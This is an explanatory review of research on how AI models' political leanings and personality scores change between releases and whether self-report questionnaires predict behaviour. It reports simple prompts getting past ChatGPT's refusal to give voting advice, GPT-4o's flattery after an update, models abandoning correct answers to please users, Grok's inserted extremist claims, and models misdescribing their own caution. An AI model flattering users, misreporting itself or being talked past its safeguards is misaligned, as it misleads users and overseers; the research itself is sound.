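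OpenAI replied that the study used the developer API, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get around the refusal, and that the resulting choices largely matched his earlier results. The Princeton audit partly supports both. Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. About a week after the vote, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those were Democrats. The rate was the same with memory on and off. Either the end of the election or the past tense may have loosened the restriction, and the audit doesn't show which. In both cases, under slightly different conditions, the model made choices that it had otherwise refused to make.

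How much this matters depends on how often people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of US conversations included requests for voting advice, while 0.51% concerned elections or voting in general. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that by Election Day more than 5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. Most users still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where voters tend to know least. Ballot measures carry no party label, so a forced-choice test built only on congressional and governors' races is weak evidence of how a new release would answer questions about them.

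## Tracing a shift to pretraining, post-training or the system prompt

Even after correcting for every artifact, a tester may find that a new release scores further right, or less agreeable, than the one before it. Comparing the two releases cannot explain why. The developer has usually changed the pretraining data, the size of the network, the post-training, the default reasoning setting and the system prompt, and the difference in scores is the combined effect of all five. In the terms Lin borrows from experimental method, the comparison lacks internal validity because it cannot link the change in score to any single change in the model.

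Researchers have drawn causal conclusions from such comparisons anyway. An early example, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), examined OpenAI's GPT-3 series and suggested that reinforcement learning may have moved the latest model further from human moral profiles. That is plausible, but OpenAI could have changed other things at the same step. Krishna and colleagues attribute the differences they found between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to post-training, arguing that the two models very probably share a base model. Their evidence for the shared base is an analysis by an outside research firm, SemiAnalysis, not a statement from OpenAI. Even if the models do share a base, the differences could come from post-training or the reasoning setting.

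Isolating a cause requires changing one thing at a time, and most of the experiments that do so use open models.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its tuned version | Pretraining and size | All of post-training |
| Checkpoints saved during post-training | Everything before the first checkpoint | One stage of post-training |
| A model before and after character training | The starting model | The trained character |
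| One version under two system prompts | The weights | The prompt |

### Base models and their tuned versions

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The base models scored close to the centre, about where random answers would put them. Rozado called the result inconclusive. The difference suggests that post-training creates the left lean, but 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, and on a sample of their replies, his automated scorer agreed with his own reading only 56% of the time.

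Incoherent answers can hide a political lean that a base model already has. Suppose the model's coherent answers average −4, but it answers only 40% of the items coherently and the rest at random, with an average of about 0. It will score about −1.6. If post-training raises the coherent share to 95% without changing the lean, the score becomes about −3.8, and a tester would report that post-training had moved the model 2.2 points to the left.

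Rozado's 2025 study supports this reading. It found that base models leaned mildly left in their choice of partisan phrases, their policy recommendations and their tone about politicians, but scored at the centre on political tests. Chat models leaned left on all four measures, and more strongly than base models.

Base models also have response biases that can look like opinions on a political test. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, and the tuned version answered "no" to 1,156. The base version of Llama 8B answered mostly "yes" (790 answers), while the tuned version answered mostly "no" (656).

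The best evidence that the direction of a model's political lean is set before post-training comes from OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They combined several wordings of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled every combination 30 times. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, the base model and all the tuned checkpoints leaned in the same direction and differed only in strength.

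The researchers also classified samples of the training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in the data for the first stage of post-training. The stances in each dataset correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with those of the model trained on it. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on eight policy areas and the pretraining datasets of different developers had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. OLMo's stances would therefore probably also match a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and not a cause.

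Showing that pretraining causes a trait would require changing the pretraining data and keeping everything else fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses this design to argue that pretraining on text about AI can make a model more or less aligned, depending on how the text describes AI. It also scores the base models on 8,000 multiple-choice personality questions, taking the most probable option as the answer. This avoids invalid replies, but it would not have helped with OLMo's constant "no".

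*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) instead describes tuning as narrowing the range of political voices a model adopts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B takes on whatever political voice the prompt suggests. It continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, and a sentence about abortion access with an argument for a right to abortion. The tuned version summarised both sides. Tam also measured where 84 prompts fell on a line in the model's activations that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The range was 1.75 for the base model and 0.40 for the tuned one. Because Tam derived the line from the tuned model, the base model's positions on it do not reliably indicate left or right, and only the difference in spread is informative.

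On this account, tuning narrows a range of voices to one cautious voice, and forced-choice questions may produce the left lean found in other studies. They cannot fully explain it, because the chat models Rozado tested also leaned left when they wrote policy recommendations freely.

Tuning also changes personality scores, with tuned models describing themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than base models, according to *The Personality Illusion* (2025). In matched pairs of base and tuned models, however, Song and colleagues found that prosocial scores on a second measure of values rose in seven comparisons, fell in five and did not change on average. These shifts did not consistently match those on the questionnaires.

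### Checkpoints saved during post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model on the pairs and penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. SimPO, a simpler variant, stops doing so once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

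Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through these stages and tested checkpoints along the way. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five replies to each. GPT-4o judged how likely each reply was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The drift during a stage is

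M = p(end) − p(start)

where p is the average probability of one of those stances.

SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, hardly changed the neutral share and raised support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach political positions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which explains the difference.

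Preference optimisation on a popular dataset then moved the models less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values. They call the effect of preference optimisation "minimal", but this understates it. The largest change they report for this stage, a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action under SimPO, is nearly twice the change Alpaca produced in support for immigration. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance, so they built a dataset in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO did not raise it. PPO moved the model further when the penalty was weaker.

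Other work on checkpoints disagrees about which stage matters most:

- The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On refusals, cheating at a coding task and responses to ethical dilemmas, the results were much like those of the released models. The team does not extend the finding to other families.
- *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 abandoned an answer it knew when the prompt hinted at another. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change at any stage.
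- In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the overall proportion of bias in OLMo 3 7B was about 18% after pretraining, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a last stage of reinforcement learning.
- *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which passed through the same stages, the preference never appeared.

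The tuning data account for much of this disagreement. The Instruct model's preference pairs compared chat replies, which differ in how an assistant behaves. The Think model's pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, so they contained little about harmlessness. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with synthetic pairs also showed that a stage can move a score when its data contrast the quality that the score measures. The two OLMo models may differ in other ways, so that comparison is only suggestive.

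Google DeepMind reports that removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often doesn't remove the trait from the model. A tester who finds nothing political in a tuning dataset therefore can't conclude that tuning had no effect on the model's politics.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers also train for character directly, as Anthropic does with the political traits it publishes. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the procedure in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, each as about ten first-person statements. They then trained each persona into tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in two steps. First, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the replies of a larger model playing the persona over its own. Then they had the model write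 12,000 texts about itself and conversations with itself, and trained it on the results.

Maiya and colleagues measured the effect with a test they invented, which Krishna and colleagues later borrowed, in which a model silently picks one of two traits to adopt. They tested three models from different developers, with different pretraining. The models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training on the loving persona and 0.87 after, which made them nearly as alike as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are in Krishna and colleagues' data. Successive generations could likewise match because a developer repeated the same character training on a new base model.

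The trained character also lasted better than a prompted one. When users told the models to stop role-playing, those with a persona in the system prompt often fell back into the generic assistant, while the trained models mostly did not. The training had little effect on general ability. Llama with the loving persona lost at most 2.2 percentage points on any of five standard benchmarks, so benchmark scores might not reveal that a developer had changed a model's character.

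The evidence has two weaknesses. GLM-4.5 Air both wrote the training replies and judged which trait a reply showed, so its judgments may favour its own style. All three models are also far smaller than a commercial flagship, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each.

### One version under different prompts

When only the system prompt changes, it must account for any difference beyond run-to-run noise. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for detecting ideological changes on the system prompt of Grok 4, which xAI publishes on GitHub. The researchers compared the published prompt with a copy they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and concluded that their method works on both long commercial prompts and short artificial ones. They tried only one rewritten prompt.

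Grok also provides the best-known public cases. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of its bot on X, and started publishing its prompts. In July xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Days later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI deleted the line. The company later attributed the posts to a code change outside the language model that had brought back outdated instructions. A published prompt is therefore useful evidence, but the model may also receive other text.

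After a GPT-4o update in April 2025 made the model more flattering, OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It reduced the flattery with a new system prompt, then restored the earlier version of the model. The update included several other changes, and even with full access to its own records, OpenAI could say only that the changes together may have caused the flattery.

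### What an outsider can rule out

Someone with only API access to two commercial versions can still eliminate some explanations, in this order:

1. **Identity.** Check that each identifier refers to one fixed version and is not an alias.
2. **Noise and artifacts.** Confirm that the shift exceeds the variation between runs and wordings, and that it survives corrections for answer style and missing answers.
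3. **The product.** Test both versions without a system prompt. If a shift seen in the app disappears, the likely causes are the prompt, the user settings or the choice of model behind the app. If it remains, the app's prompt is not needed to explain it.
4. **Reasoning.** Give both versions the same reasoning setting, first off and then on where possible, and see whether the shift remains.
5. **Size.** Compare the large and small models of one generation. If they differ as much as the two generations do, size could explain the shift.

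Where the developer has published the prompts of both releases, the tester can go beyond step 3 and run each version under each prompt. These are invented scores on an economic axis:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| New version | −2.8 | −1.2 |

Users saw a move from −3.0 to −1.2, or 1.8 points to the right. The new system prompt accounts for 1.4 points with the old model and 1.6 with the new model, an average of 1.5. The new model accounts for 0.2 points under the old prompt and 0.4 under the new prompt, an average of 0.3. Five-sixths of the move came from the system prompt, which the developer could quickly change back, so attributing the shift to the new model would be mostly wrong.

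The remaining 0.3 points come from the weights or from systems around the model that the tester can't see. With only API access, the tester can't tell how much is due to new pretraining data, a different model size, new SFT examples, a new reward or a rewritten character. Studies of open models suggest looking first at SFT if the model stays neutral more or less often than before, and at preference data if the change is in a score that SFT doesn't affect. They can't show what happened inside a particular company.

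To identify the cause of a shift, researchers would need the developer to disclose whether the two versions share a base model, how the checkpoints between them scored, what changed in the tuning data and rewards, and when the system prompt changed and how. Without this information, they can accurately report the size of the shift under matched prompts and list the causes that the tests have not ruled out.

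## Testing whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

When a new version scores half a point lower on agreeableness, readers usually want to know whether it will treat people differently. Correcting for answer style and memorized items makes the score cleaner but doesn't show whether it predicts behaviour, which is a question of validity. There are several kinds of evidence for validity, and each requires something different from a comparison between versions.

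| Form of validity | Evidence for it | What a comparison between versions needs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Items for one trait rise and fall together, and separately from items for other traits | The same items group together in both versions, or the two scores measure different things |
| Agreement with related tests (convergent validity) | Scores on two tests of one trait correlate | The change appears on both tests |
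| Prediction of behaviour (ecological validity, if the behaviour is realistic) | Scores track what the model does when nobody asks about its character | The version with the higher score shows more of the behaviour |

In humans, correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Questions about a person's intention to do one particular thing predict better, at about .47. A model's Big Five score could therefore be as valid as a person's and still predict little about its behaviour on any single task.

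### The case for validity

Serapio-García and colleagues make the fullest case that the scores are meaningful. In larger instruction-tuned models, reliable scores agreed across inventories and correlated as expected with tests of related qualities, and prompted profiles also showed in social media posts. Jung and colleagues rate eight of the 18 models as high in both reliability and validity.

The posts only weakly support comparing model versions by their questionnaire scores, because the same prompt shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers. Showing that a default score is valid requires models that nobody has prompted to differ.

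Jung and colleagues gave their 17 models the three questionnaires without personas, and the scores were related much as they are in people. Models that scored higher on racism also scored higher on sexism (rank correlation .47). Models with higher authority scores scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and those with higher fairness scores scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). These correlations are evidence of convergent validity, though a general tendency to reject offensive statements could produce some of the pattern.

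### Items written for models

If Big Five scores fail to predict what models do, this may be because the Big Five describe how people differ, not how chatbots differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

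Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, on the 240 items that were plain statements. Five groups emerged, and 100 items fitted them well enough to keep:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
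- boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated answers
- verbosity: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor, the five groups reappeared in a separate half of the runs, and scores from repeated runs correlated at .965 or more.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts that each invited one of the five tendencies without requiring it. Each model answered each prompt five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every reply except those from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

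| Factor | Self-report with people's ratings | Self-report with model judges | People's ratings with model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

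People and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched either group's ratings. The average correlation between these self-descriptions and people's ratings was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18.

A correlation can be converted into the claim that a tester usually wants to make. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r across models, then for two models picked at random the one with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour with probability

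½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .09 this is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. At .40 it is 63%.

Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect self-report couldn't correlate with them much above the square root of their reliability. That ceiling is about .56 for verbosity and .79 for guardedness. The correlation for verbosity reached 71% of its ceiling. Guardedness was the clearest failure. People rated it more reliably than any other factor and agreed best with the model judges on it, yet its correlation with self-report was slightly negative. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

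Verbosity is only a partial exception. Its interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (.12), but they made somewhat more unrequested offers of help (.35). The verbosity factor also changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

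The study has other limits. Several models come from the same families, so the 25 aren't independent, and individual raters agreed only modestly. The study used only twenty prompts, which Contreras had carried over from an earlier plan and reassigned to the five factors. A larger set of prompts could raise the correlations, but they would have to rise a great deal for the scores to be useful for comparing two versions.

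### When model judges agree with self-report

Validating a questionnaire with model judges alone can be misleading, as the row for responsiveness shows. Self-report had a correlation of .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but this was one test among many and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The gap would not matter if it were ordinary noise around a single shared quality, so Contreras tested that possibility. Suppose one quality drives the self-report, the people's ratings and the judges' ratings, with strengths a, c and b. The three correlations are then

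self-report and people = ac

self-report and judges = ab

judges and people = bc

If self-report, judges and people all measure the same trait with independent errors, and correlate with that trait at a, b and c, then their pairwise correlations are ab, bc and ac. Multiplying the first two gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac because b is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and people should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is .18, which suggests that self-report and the judges share something that people do not. But with only 25 models, the uncertainty is wide enough that the true correlations may satisfy the bound, so this evidence is tentative.

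One possible cause is that the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas of what a good assistant sounds like. Length and formatting don't explain it, since the correlation with the judges remained when Contreras controlled for both. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal the problem, because judges that share a bias agree with one another. Verbosity can be checked against word count, which had a correlation of .87 with the judges' ratings and .44 with people's. A tester who relies on model judges should therefore have people rate a sample of the same replies.

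### Scores and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* approached the question with tasks that psychologists use on people. Twelve tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They also did tasks that yielded five measures:

- how many cards a model turns over in a game where each card may bring a gain or a loss
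- how strongly it pairs the names of social groups with good or bad words
- how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions
- how much that confidence changes when it reviews its answer
- whether it abandons its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagrees

About 24% of the links between a trait and a measure were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. Prompting models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user.

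The study also compared six base models with their tuned versions. Tuning made Big Five scores at least 40% less variable across runs and made the traits relate to one another more as they do in people. For instance, all five traits predicted self-regulation in tuned models, but only conscientiousness and agreeableness did in base models. The study did not test the base models on the tasks, so it can't show whether tuning made self-descriptions better or worse predictors of behaviour.

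Its analysis is also narrower than its title suggests. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each language model, using 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. This tests whether runs of the same model with higher agreeableness scores also defer more to the user. Much of the variation between those runs is noise, so the lack of a link is unsurprising and doesn't rule out a link between models. Contreras compared 25 models and also found little evidence of a link.

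Some of the same researchers later tested whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were about to be tested on, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of .40 on risk-taking, giving in to the user, and honesty about confidence. Even then, Big Five scores did not reliably predict behaviour. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

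Much of the link disappeared when the questions and the task took place in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to the user | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive link overall. The link weakened mostly because the models' behaviour changed. Models answered the questions similarly in both conditions, but whether they gave in to the user in one condition did not predict whether they did so in the other. The questions had influenced what the models did next. A test of whether a score predicts ordinary use therefore needs to keep the questionnaire out of the conversation that measures the behaviour.

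The negative figures for stereotyping are the most stable in the table. In conditions where a model stated a stronger intention to sort names without bias, it then produced more stereotyped pairings, so a tester who compared only stated intentions would rank the conditions in the wrong order.

### Everyday replies, letters and advice

Song and colleagues used material closer to everyday chatbot use than card games: the real questions and ready-made replies in Value Portrait, where human raters had linked each reply to values and traits. For each of eight open models, they calculated the probability of each of the five replies to a question, rather than having the model write its own. They scored each value or trait by the average log-probability of the replies linked to it. They then ranked the ten values and, separately, the five traits, and compared these rankings with those from long and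 short questionnaires.

| Rankings compared | Ten Schwartz values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | .28 | .11 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other much more than with the replies. Power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than in the questionnaires for all eight models, but most other values moved up in some models and down in others. A tester therefore could not correct for the differences with a formula.

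Correlating rankings of only five traits is crude, and the correlations for single models ranged from −.80 to .90. The method also favours short replies, since every extra word lowers a reply's total probability, though the gap remained when the researchers averaged over tokens. More importantly, they checked that the comparison works in people. Human raters found a reply more like their own thinking when its values matched their questionnaire answers, so the questionnaires and replies are connected in people, even if weakly.

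Jung and colleagues chose tasks closer to decisions that affect people. They paired the sexism questionnaire with writing reference letters for male and female candidates, and the racism questionnaire with advising Black and white users on where to live in ten American cities. For moral foundations, they asked for advice on dilemmas such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. They analysed sixteen models, having excluded one that failed to follow the instructions.

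The researchers scored the letters with an odds ratio. If words such as "warm" and "caring" make up 2% of the words in letters for women and 1% in letters for men, the ratio is about 2, and anything above 1 counts as stereotyped. For housing, they compared the neighbourhoods that a model suggested to each group on income, rent, poverty and similar measures.

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with these results. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but still used many words about warmth in its letters for women. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but give more unequal housing advice. A tester who compared a small old model with its larger successor could therefore report an improvement even though the successor's housing advice was more unequal.

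Word counts and neighbourhood statistics are narrow measures, and each questionnaire had only one task to predict. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger trained refusals or disagreement, while a request for a letter does not. If so, the questionnaire partly measures how well a model recognises an offensive statement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched the tasks more closely to the questions by turning the questionnaire statements into scenarios. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios.

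Some mismatches in such scenarios are reasonable, because a general statement about one's habits allows exceptions. For example, a model may say that it tends to recommend considering the other person's view, and then advise against doing so when that person is plainly causing harm.

### Why consistent answers are not enough

These results fit poorly with alphas above .90 and near-perfect repeatability. Response bias can inflate alpha, but Contreras's items showed little of it on the factors with balanced keying, so it can't be the whole explanation. The rest may come from models recognising what an item measures and answering to match, as Song and colleagues' results with reworded items suggest.

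To see how recognisable the original items are, the researchers gave models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the models averaged between .69 and .83 on four questionnaires and .09 on the everyday replies. Consistency followed the same pattern. The value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' answers to the PVQ-40, against 23% expected by chance, and 4% of the variation in the reply probabilities, which is what chance would give.

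Post-training appears to strengthen this habit. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the explained share on the original PVQ-40 items from 42% to 61%, while the share on the reworded items stayed at about 45%. All four pairs showed this difference, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance (p = .0625).

Repeatable scores don't show that a questionnaire predicts behaviour, because a model that has learned to call itself careful will do so on every run, however it handles risky requests. Contreras wrote scenario items, which asked what the model would do instead of how much it agreed with a statement. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on plain statements about the same subjects (average correlation −.07). Consistent answers in one format are therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer in another, let alone how it will behave.

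### What the scores could still be good for

Some researchers reject the exercise on conceptual grounds. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, found that models' test responses fully met none of six defining characteristics of personality. On this view, giving a model an agreeableness score is a category mistake, even if the score is reliable.

Jung and colleagues raise a related difficulty about who the respondent is. Factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha need many respondents who differ from one another. If a model is one individual, testing it gives only one respondent. If a model is a population, the tester has to create its members with personas, and the result depends on the personas chosen. Contreras and Meyer and colleagues avoid this choice by treating each of many models as one respondent, but models from one developer are more closely related than people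 in a survey usually are.

These objections are good reasons not to describe a score as a personality, but the score may still be useful, because a number can predict behaviour even if the theory behind it is wrong. Contreras tested this more directly by replacing the human traits with tendencies observed in chatbots. Self-report still did not predict behaviour, so the human trait terms can't be the main cause of the mismatch. The cause might be the rating-scale format, which Contreras kept.

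The evidence above is consistent with a weaker claim, that questionnaire answers can identify a model. Shao and colleagues identified models this way, which requires only that each version answer consistently and differently from the others. A company that relies on an alias such as chat-latest could repeat a questionnaire every week and treat a sudden change in the answers as a sign that the developer had replaced the model. It would then have to test the model's behaviour separately to see whether anything important had changed.

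Contreras proposes also using the scores as a record of how post-training taught a model to describe itself. This fits the evidence from base and tuned models, and it makes changes between versions worth reporting as changes in self-description. If self-reported guardedness falls, the developer has probably changed, deliberately or not, how the model talks about its caution. This matters because users may rely on what a chatbot tells them about its own limits or leanings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Comparing self-descriptions with people's ratings across releases would show whether a developer's models are becoming more accurate about themselves.

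### The missing test

None of these studies tests the inference behind most headlines about new versions, which is that a change in score between two releases predicts a change in behaviour. They compare different models at one time, or different runs of one model. The comparison across models could give too gloomy an answer. Suppose a version's score is

S = aT + U + e

where T is its real tendency to behave in a certain way, a is how strongly the score reflects it, U is a habit of self-description unrelated to behaviour, and e is noise. The change between two versions is

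ΔS = aΔT + ΔU + Δe

If a developer trains the same habits of self-description into each release, ΔU is close to zero, and the change in score could be informative even though scores can't be compared across developers. If the developer revises those habits at each release, ΔU could be much larger than the other contributions to the change in score.

The closest existing evidence suggests that changes in questionnaire scores may not predict changes in behaviour. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions to see how tuning changed their questionnaire profiles and their replies. The replies changed in similar ways across the four pairs (average cosine similarity .78, where 1 means the same pattern of change), but within a pair these changes did not resemble the changes on the PVQ-40 (−.10). However, the difference between a base model and its tuned version is larger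 than most differences between successive releases, and the study measured the probabilities of fixed replies rather than behaviour.

A direct test would compare successive versions from several model families, matched as far as possible for size and reasoning setting and run without a system prompt. Each version would answer balanced, newly written items in several wordings. In separate conversations, it would respond to ordinary requests that leave room for traits such as agreeableness or caution to appear. People would see the two versions' replies to the same request side by side, unnamed and in random order, and say which is more agreeable, cautious or opinionated. Model judges could extend the sample once their judgements of changes between versions were found to agree with people's.

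The design should include two kinds of control pair. The first, Kaplan's null test, runs the same version through the whole procedure twice. The second compares a version with and without a direct instruction, such as to refuse anything doubtful. If raters miss that difference, they can't be expected to notice a subtler one between releases.

The ratings would have to be much more reliable than Contreras's, because subtracting two noisy measurements adds their noise. If both versions' ratings have reliability r and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of c across families, the reliability of the difference is

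(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = .62, the highest value in Contreras's study, and c = .5, this is only .24. Raising r to .80 would increase it to .60. For the factors with a reliability of .31, reaching .80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or about 330 per model instead of 37.

The number of pairs of successive versions is the harder constraint. Detecting a correlation of .40 between changes in score and changes in behaviour would take roughly 50 pairs, about as many as eight families with seven versions each could supply. Detecting a correlation of .20, which is typical between personality scores and behaviour in people, would take about 190. Neighbouring pairs also share a version, so if that version's score is too high, for example, the change leading to it will be overestimated and the change after it underestimated. The analysis therefore has to treat each family, rather than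 each pair, as the independent unit.

The simplest way to report the result is the share of pairs in which score and behaviour moved in the same direction, but this needs a corrected baseline. If 80% of new releases score higher on agreeableness and 80% seem warmer to raters, the directions would match in 68% of pairs even if the two were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The researchers should publish their predictions before collecting the ratings and report each trait separately. In the existing studies, self-report did better on verbosity and honesty about confidence than on caution or deference to the user, so success with one trait wouldn't justify claims about another.
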